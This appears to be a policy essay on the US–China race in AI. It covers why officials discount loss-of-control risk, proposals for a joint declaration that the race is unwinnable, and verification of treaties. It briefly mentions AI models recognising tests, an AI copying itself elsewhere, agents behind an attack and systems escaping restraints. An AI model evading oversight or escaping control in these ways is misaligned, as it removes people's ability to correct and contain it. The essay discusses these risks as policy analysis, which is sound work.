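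The first and last of these are serious obstacles to a treaty on superintelligence, because officials would have to verify limits on something whose power they cannot agree on. Sullivan concludes that the two countries should start senior-level talks immediately. He also wants the United States to keep its lead, and he lists a misaligned system last among the dangers, as something that "one can imagine" when looking further ahead.

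His experience in office helps explain why officials might concentrate on easier problems. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Hardly anyone disagrees with that principle, yet the statement took more than a year to negotiate. An official who has been through that negotiation may well regard an agreement to give up superintelligence as hopeless.

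### What officials can measure

According to Danzig's report, nobody can reliably estimate the risk of losing control of new military technologies. A bureaucracy can easily measure its own speed, however. The January memo told commanders to treat "cycle time and adoption rates" as decisive. Under the Department of War's (2026) strategy, the leaders of its main AI projects must show progress to the deputy secretary every month and have a first demonstration ready within six months. Each service had 30 days to name at least three further projects. Project leaders must explain missed deadlines, but there is no monthly figure for misalignment. Such a figure might be worse than none if it were based on tests that models can recognise.

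Officials can also count a rival's chips, models and spending, so the rival's progress looks like a more certain risk than loss of control. Such estimates have been badly wrong before. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but by 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had very few intercontinental missiles and that the United States was well ahead. A lead in AI may also mean less than it seems. Lawfare, a website on national security law, points out that knowledge about AI leaks to rivals, and objects that a race needs a finish line, which competition in military AI lacks.

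### Who gets the blame

An official who recommends slowing down takes a personal risk, because everyone will know whose advice it was if the rival then pulls ahead. Even if the slowdown prevents a catastrophe, nobody will be able to prove it did.

Fear of blame could distort the decision whether to race. Suppose racing carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and a 10 per cent risk that the rival gets ahead. Slowing down cuts the first risk to 2 per cent but raises the second to 30 per cent. If falling behind counts as 1 unit of harm and catastrophe as 10, the expected harm is 1.1 units from racing and 0.5 from slowing down, so the country should slow down. But an official who expects to be blamed only for falling behind will compare 10 per cent with 30 per cent and recommend racing.

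The evidence that officials think like this is indirect, and consists mostly of what happens to people who argue for restraint in public. Transformer reports that conservatives accused Senator Bernie Sanders of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials when he discussed international cooperation with two Chinese scientists at the Capitol. In the same article, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, calls it an open secret in Washington that attaching the word "China" to a proposal gets it done.

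Fear of blame can also push politicians to take loss of control seriously, because a politician who had ignored a warning about it would be heavily blamed if a serious accident followed. In September 2026, after people at Anthropic warned that AI could end humanity, one House Democrat said that Congress should act "with urgency" (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*).

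### Experts with something to sell

Governments get much of their knowledge of advanced AI from the companies that build it. Mitre opened testimony by asking what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million of the world's best programmers, a scenario in which officials would learn of the model from the company. The government has also lost experts. Rendall and colleagues note that in early 2025 the Trump administration's cost-cutting department tried to dismiss all federal employees still on probation, a group that included most of those working on AI.

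Many of these companies gain from fear of China. Transformer repeats a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch. Scale AI, which supplies AI training data, won a Pentagon contract worth $249 million in 2022. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, its chief executive bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell the president that America must win the "AI war". Technology investors cited the Chinese threat to oppose a Californian bill that would have required safety testing, and OpenAI cited it to argue for looser copyright rules.

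Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further and calls the race between the two countries largely a fiction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his argument that the real race to AGI is mostly among companies headquartered in the United States, and that many who describe a national race stand to benefit from it. Rendall and colleagues compare this to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in the outcome exaggerated foreign threats.

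This explains the fear of China better than it explains the neglect of loss of control. Some companies have warned about both, including Anthropic, which has pressed for tighter chip controls and slower development. An official who has come to see one kind of warning as a sales pitch may see the other the same way. People worried about catastrophe have also helped build the case against China. Transformer discloses that its main funder, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, also funded two of the research groups that appear to have shaped Biden's policy.

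### Secrecy

Secrecy could keep officials from hearing objections to a race. In June 1945, Manhattan Project scientists led by James Franck warned the government that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would set off an arms race. Their report was secret, and the public could not read it until 1946, after the bombs had fallen.

A secret AGI project might silence its critics in the same way, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see nothing yet like the secrecy of the nuclear race. Researchers have criticised their employers in newspapers, and most of the warnings in this dispute are public. Ignorance in Washington now probably has more to do with the speed of events than with secrecy. Oliphant thinks the average member of Congress probably had little idea what was going on (*As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*, 2026).

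Secrecy matters more on the Chinese side. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that scholars cannot watch Beijing's internal debates, so they have to infer its intentions from public messages and successive drafts of rules. If some Chinese officials fear losing control of AI, their American counterparts are unlikely to find out and will tend to assume the worst.

### The institutions' case

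Security institutions may be right to worry more about China than about loss of control. They can see that China's forces are growing and that it might attack Taiwan. Estimates of the chance of losing control of a superintelligence differ by more than a factor of ten, even among people who study it. Some serious analysts, such as Fearon, doubt that superintelligence is a useful idea.

Earlier alarms about technology have also proved false. In the 1970s some biologists feared that newly engineered bacteria would cause epidemics, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted part of the research for several months, but no epidemic came. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a language model that now looks primitive, because people might misuse it. It released the model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. These cases are a reason to discount a warning,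 but not to ignore it. The biologists took precautions that may have helped, and people could have recovered from most of the harm GPT-2 might have caused.

The best argument for the institutions is that their effort does more good against threats they know how to reduce, such as cyberattacks, because nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. Suppose a billion dollars could cut the risk of a crippling Chinese cyberattack from 10 per cent to 8, or the risk of losing control of AI from 10 per cent to 9.9. Even if loss of control were ten times as bad, the money would do twice as much good against the cyberattack.

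This is a good reason to spend money on defence, but a weaker reason to race. A ministry that leaves alignment to others can still avoid shortening the time they have to work on it. Some spending helps against both dangers. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), recommends better protection for the files that make up a trained model. This would hinder Chinese spies and might also make it harder for an AI system to copy itself elsewhere.

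Danzig himself now wants the Pentagon to move faster in one respect. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he says that it does not need a wake-up call about AI but does need "to get out of bed". He has not necessarily changed his mind since 2018, because a country can hurry to defend its networks against AI without hurrying to build a superintelligence. However, people in a large bureaucracy may not distinguish between the two.

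Scepticism may even make the world safer in one way. Rendall and colleagues observe that a government has little reason to bomb a rival's data centres to stop superintelligence being built if it thinks superintelligence is science fiction.

### What Washington has promised

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025 with "Winning the Race" in its title. It contains more than 90 actions for the federal government, according to Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race*. They include removing regulations, speeding up data centre construction and buying more AI for the government, especially for defence. The plan does not require companies to show that they can control what they build.

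*U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) contrasts the Trump and Biden administrations' approaches to the AI race. Biden's officials thought the United States could lead the race but not necessarily win it, and they tried to slow China down while promoting safety at home. Trump's officials believe the race can and should be won, which for them mainly means that the world runs on American chips and models. They are less worried about AGI than Biden's officials were, and one White House adviser called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction". Werbach adds that the Trump administration kept some federal work on alignment when it cut back other work on AI governance, because it recognised that alignment failures could be catastrophic.

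On 14 September 2026, after warnings from Anthropic, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" ("Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...", Associated Press, September 2026). The same day, Basu (2026) wrote in *Washington's AI paralysis* that agreement on federal regulation was "almost unimaginable this year".

On 29 September six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", so the term's use in the accord and the order doesn't show that the government is planning for AI far more capable than people. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in "What's In A Name?..." (November 2026) that the order leaves the legal definition of AI unchanged.

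On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, "Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...", October 2026). The announcement made one official responsible for the subject but did not itself require any company to do anything. Putting an intelligence chief in charge could also reinforce the habit of looking for foreign enemies.

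In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, November 2026, "Trump says AI risks can be managed..."), but the remark created no rule. Later that month he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, November 2026, "Trump warns against robust regulations...").

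Of these steps, only the accord commits companies to anything definite. Reuters reports in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026) that the six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know what the auditors will check. The commitments are voluntary, so breaking them would not in itself be illegal.

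### What Beijing says

Chinese leaders talk about control of AI more readily than Trump does. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts that in April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China must prepare for "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI. In the same speech he called AI a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that at the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi said China and the United States had a responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control". Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is".

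It is hard to know what Xi meant by "human control", which could refer to a superintelligence, to weapons or to the Party's authority over technology, and his remark committed China to nothing. Chinese plans also contain little about superintelligence. Transformer finds no mention of it, or of AGI, in the government's main plan for spreading AI through the economy, and in the five-year plan of March 2026 the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. A government that expects AI to be more like electricity than like the atomic bomb has less reason both to race for superintelligence and to fear losing control of it.

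China has more binding rules on AI than the United States, including requirements for chatbots offered to the public. Such requirements apply when a company releases a product, but loss of control could begin earlier, inside the company.

Many in Beijing also suspect that American talk of safety is meant to hold China back. Sullivan describes the Chinese government as "inherently sceptical" of American proposals to reduce risk. The suspicion has some basis, since Amodei also asked Washington to deny China chips in his plan to slow AI down. At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of the American Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China arguing for safeguards.

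Some Americans have the same suspicion about China. After Sanders spoke with the Chinese scientists, the head of a lobby group funded by Meta claimed that Chinese propaganda was meant to persuade Americans to stop building data centres, and that politicians who called for more regulation were falling for it. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reports that each government sees the other as the problem.

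### Changed minds or changed words

In less than two months, Trump went from saying "hoax" to saying "I don't mind guardrails." He still put competition with China first, since he accepted guardrails only if they did not put the United States far behind. A government that believed the no-winner argument would be willing to give up some of its lead for safety, at least if China did the same, and the United States has not yet offered to do that.

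Talks between the United States and China also suggest that loss of control gets little weight. Fear of catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for the September summit, according to Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). American officials had hoped to hold at least one round of talks devoted to AI before the summit. But *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reports that, after many delays, AI had to share a meeting with trade.

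Analysts who advise governments have gone further than leaders in taking advanced AI and its risks seriously. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the report of a workshop co-hosted by the Canadian prime minister's department, concludes that governments must prepare for the possibility of AGI or superintelligence within five years. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that a country's gain from AI is what remains after subtracting the losses from accidents and misuse, so managing risk is part of competing well. Officials who want to win can accept this argument without changing their aims. But it justifies safety only as far as safety helps a country compete, so it would not persuade a government to stop if stopping meant losing.

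The accord's use of outside auditors is the most practical change so far, and it could matter if companies give the auditors enough access. It would be tested if an auditor found a serious fault in an American model while a Chinese company was close behind, and the White House had to decide whether it wanted the model delayed.

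## Proposals for leaders to declare the race unwinnable

Trump and Xi could make it easier for their officials to recommend restraint by jointly declaring that a race to build AI nobody can control cannot be won and must never be run. The declaration would be modeled on the 1985 statement in which Reagan and Gorbachev agreed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

Explicit proposals for leaders to declare the race unwinnable seem to be rare. Beall came close when he told Congress that the contest for superintelligence could only be survived, but he was advising one government rather than drafting a joint statement for two. The Elders, a group of senior statespeople, have published a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons that says we must "disarm the next arms race". It adds that no government should permit fully automated self-improvement by AI unless people can monitor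 and halt the systems. These passages condemn an AI arms race, but not on the ground that the winner would lose too.

Most opponents of racing ask for a treaty or a law instead of a declaration. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition. Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* calls for stronger safeguards and more regulation. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) calls on every country to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and halt the most dangerous development. Anyone who expects superintelligence to kill everybody has reason to prefer such measures, since a government can sign a declaration and continue as before.

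How much a declaration meant would depend on its wording. A government that trusted its own engineers could sign a statement that no one wins if alignment fails, and still race. In 1985 Reagan and Gorbachev also promised that they would "not seek to achieve military superiority", according to the text on The American Presidency Project. The equivalent for AI would be a promise not to seek a decisive strategic advantage through superintelligence. That promise would restrict what a government could do, but it would be very hard to get from an administration that has put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan.

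### How words could change behaviour

Two presidents in a trust dilemma might both fear losing control of AI and race anyway, because neither knows the other is afraid. A private message would only partly solve this, because Trump could tell Xi that he was worried but would not know whether Xi believed him. If both said publicly that they were worried, each would know the other's stated view and know that the other knew his. Game theorists call this common knowledge.

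A declaration would also protect officials who recommend slowing down, because they could quote the president. In the earlier example of an official who fears blame only for falling behind, slowing down cuts the risk of catastrophe by 8 percentage points but raises the risk of falling behind by 20. If the official also expects blame for a catastrophe, and fears it more than two and a half times as much as blame for falling behind, slowing down becomes the safer advice for the official to give. A signed warning would make blame for a catastrophe more likely, but this would matter only if officials also feared smaller disasters, because nobody would be left to hold an inquiry after one that killed everyone.

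Later negotiators could use the declaration as a starting point. The 1985 statement tied the principle to existing work by committing both governments to speed up their arms talks. Reagan and Gorbachev repeated the sentence in Moscow in 1988, as Alpha History records, and Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed it in June 2021, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. For more than 35 years, negotiators have argued about every weapon without having to argue again about whether anyone could win a nuclear war.

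### What a declaration would leave undone

Nobody could verify compliance with a bare statement that the race is unwinnable, because it would not require anyone to do anything specific. Inspectors can check the number of chips in a data centre or the size of a training run, but they need a stated limit to compare those figures with.

The word "uncontrolled" would also be ambiguous, since it could describe a race without rules or a race to build AI that escapes human control. A government with any safety rules could say the first meaning did not apply to it. The second requires someone to judge whether a system is under control, and Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute could not agree on whether training had improved models that both had studied closely. "Superintelligence" would be no clearer, because a promise not to race for it would cover chatbots as the White House uses the term.

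Private companies build the most advanced American AI, and a joint statement by two presidents would not legally bind them. But companies can make their own promises. On 9 November 2026, ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) with the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. They agreed to set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models, the most advanced ones, and to publish non-sensitive findings. The declaration lists loss of control among the risks the framework should cover.

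This goes further than the leaders' texts in one respect, because developers themselves have signed it. But Google, Meta and the Chinese companies were not on the list that the Canadian prime minister's office published that day. OpenAI and Anthropic have also weakened earlier safety commitments, citing competitors as a reason, so a signature guarantees little when a rival is close.

### What leaders have agreed so far

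In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan describes this as the two countries' first substantive joint statement on the national-security risks of AI. The commitment is fairly clear, because a system that could launch a nuclear missile without a person's decision would break it. It is also narrow, because a country could comply fully while racing to build superintelligence.

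On 21 September 2026 Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It says that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and makes three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
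3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI passes certain levels of capability.

This is almost certainly the declaration that AI must stay under human control, which Aguirre says 22 countries adopted that day, led by Finland and Norway. The date and wording match, and the leaders of Norway and Finland head the list of signatories. The number 22 probably comes from counting signatures. The first list has 22 names, but two are Finnish and one is that of the president of the European Commission, which leaves 20 countries. The text was open to further signatures, and a day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission.

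The United States and China were not among the first signatories. According to Aguirre, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI the day after the call appeared. Most of the countries that did sign have no leading AI company, so their best hope of influence may be the proposed institution, if the two leading countries ever join it.

The Future of Life Institute wanted more than the call asked for, and its policy director replied a week later with a statement, Brakel (2026), *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement*. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build better AI.

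### The Trump–Xi summits

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments then published separate accounts of what they had agreed on AI. The White House text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text, in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), describes the same two things as the seventh of eight items. (The eighth is the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta.)

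The accounts differ in two small ways. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese ministry "in November 2026". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text says "AI" throughout. If the two governments cannot use the same name for the technology in public, they would probably struggle to agree on what counts as an uncontrolled race to build it.

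The incident channel could help each government learn early about the other's accidents, and a frank report of a system escaping its restraints would be better evidence of danger than a speech. But Berkowitz points out that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough to report or what a warning would contain. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements leave out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. In addition, a government can report only what it knows. OpenAI took days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, so American officials relying on the company could not have told China sooner whose agents were responsible.

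CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same article reports that when Trump agreed to the channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

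Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. Reuters, in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), quotes him describing the agreement's scope in two different ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first would cover a drone choosing its route, while the second might cover only the start of an attack. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

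Even in its narrower form, the understanding covers more than the 2024 nuclear statement. But it would do little to prevent loss of control of a superintelligence, because a system could escape from a company before any armed force used it. A person who approves a plan drawn up by a far more capable system may also be involved without being in control.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said that they had discussed superintelligence with strong interest, but he did not define the term. Given how he used it, they may have been talking about AI in general.

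It is unclear whether the new dialogue held its November session. On 17 November EconoTimes still described the talks as due that month. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports only Bessent's speech, despite its headline. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, and Bessent had said their meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may count that discussion as the session. Their teams had discussed AI at least once before, during trade consultations just before the September summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

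The Biden–Xi statement, the Call for Control and the AI passages from the September summit don't commit anyone to slow down, and they don't mention a race to superintelligence, let alone call it unwinnable. The Call for Control comes closest, with a warning from scientists and executives that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. Bessent's account of Shenzhen mentions competition, but only to say that it will continue. He told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes the dialogue as one "without a commitment to slow AI development".

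### Stronger proposals

The draft agreement of November 2025, written by researchers at MIRI, would add the enforceable rules that a declaration lacks. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations. That is less than a tenth of what outside researchers estimate GPT-4 needed in 2022, so the limit would stop development well below the level of today's leading models. Members would track AI chips and check how they are used. They would also outlaw research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify. Each government would have to enforce these rules at home, so they would bind its companies.

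The drafters accept that governments do not yet have the political will for this. They also warn that better algorithms could weaken the agreement by making it possible to build a dangerous system with less computation than the limit allows. The limit would then have to fall, and inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind AI 2027, published a milder plan for the United States and China to carry out what Axios called a "verified slowdown". Governments might accept a slowdown more readily than a halt because companies could keep improving their products. But a slowdown is harder to define, because inspectors must judge how fast each side is moving towards a line as well as checking whether anyone has crossed it, as they would under a halt.

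A declaration could be the opening paragraph of either plan. Leaders could also issue one instead of adopting either plan, to show concerned voters that they had acted.

### Whether a signature would mean anything

Leaders could declare the race unwinnable and keep racing, which is the obvious objection to these proposals. In laboratory experiments, though, non-binding statements can be surprisingly effective. In a 1992 experiment by the economist Russell Cooper and colleagues, two players could each take a safe reward or try for a larger one, which they received only if both tried for it. Without communication they almost always took the safe reward. Both tried for the larger reward about half the time when one player could announce a plan beforehand, and about nine times in ten when both could. This favours a joint statement over a speech by one leader. But the players had nothing to gain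 by misleading each other, whereas a state that intends to race benefits if its rival holds back.

How much the United States can learn from China's signature depends on how willing China would be to sign if it planned to race anyway. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that China would hold back if America did, and a 90 per cent chance that China would sign a declaration if it had that intention. The table gives the American estimate of the chance that China would hold back, after China signs or refuses.

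| Chance that a China planning to race would sign | Confidence in restraint if China signs | Confidence in restraint if China refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 50% | 14% |
| 30% | 67% | 9% |

In the first row the signature is worthless. In the second it is just enough for a state to pause if it considers catastrophe three times as bad as victory is good, since the model by Roussel and colleagues then requires 48 per cent confidence. If the state considers catastrophe only twice as bad, it needs 79 per cent, and no signature in the table would be enough. The last column shows that refusing a public proposal would leave the two countries trusting each other less than if nobody had asked, so diplomats would do better to settle the text privately first.

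Signing is therefore informative only if it would hurt a government that plans to race. James Fearon argued in 1994 that leaders who back down from a public commitment suffer politically at home, and that democratic leaders probably suffer more. If so, Beijing could infer more from an American signature than Washington could from a Chinese one. An American president who had called the race unwinnable would have to explain to Congress why he was still asking for money to win it, while few people in China could demand that explanation from Xi.

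### Distrust and cheating

Evidence of distrust is easy to find. BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the large disputes that remained. Officials in Beijing who already distrust American talk of safety would probably distrust a declaration too.

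Supporters can reply that a declaration needs very little trust, because neither side has to give anything up. Reagan and Gorbachev signed theirs while their countries had thousands of missiles aimed at each other. But this reply undermines the answer to the first objection, because a signature that requires no sacrifice is little evidence of what a leader will do. Small, visible sacrifices would help with both problems. For example, each government could report an embarrassing incident through the new channel, or let the other's experts watch a safety test. Such steps would give some evidence of a leader's intentions without exposing the country to defeat if the other side failed to respond.

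A third worry is that the honest side will slow down while the other cheats and wins. A declaration alone sets no limits, so there is little to cheat on. The danger arises if one government takes the declaration seriously and the other does not. The risk of ruining itself would deter a cheating government only if that government believed the no-winner argument.

A treaty would depend on whether inspectors could catch a cheater in time. Suppose a country that secretly broke the agreement needed 18 months to build a superintelligence, and inspectors would notice after six. The other countries would have a year to object, impose sanctions, restart their own programmes or sabotage the offender's. Cheating would then be unattractive even to a government that did not fear losing control of its AI. But if AI doubled the speed of research, the cheater would need only nine months. If inspectors still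 took six months to notice, the others would have three months to respond.
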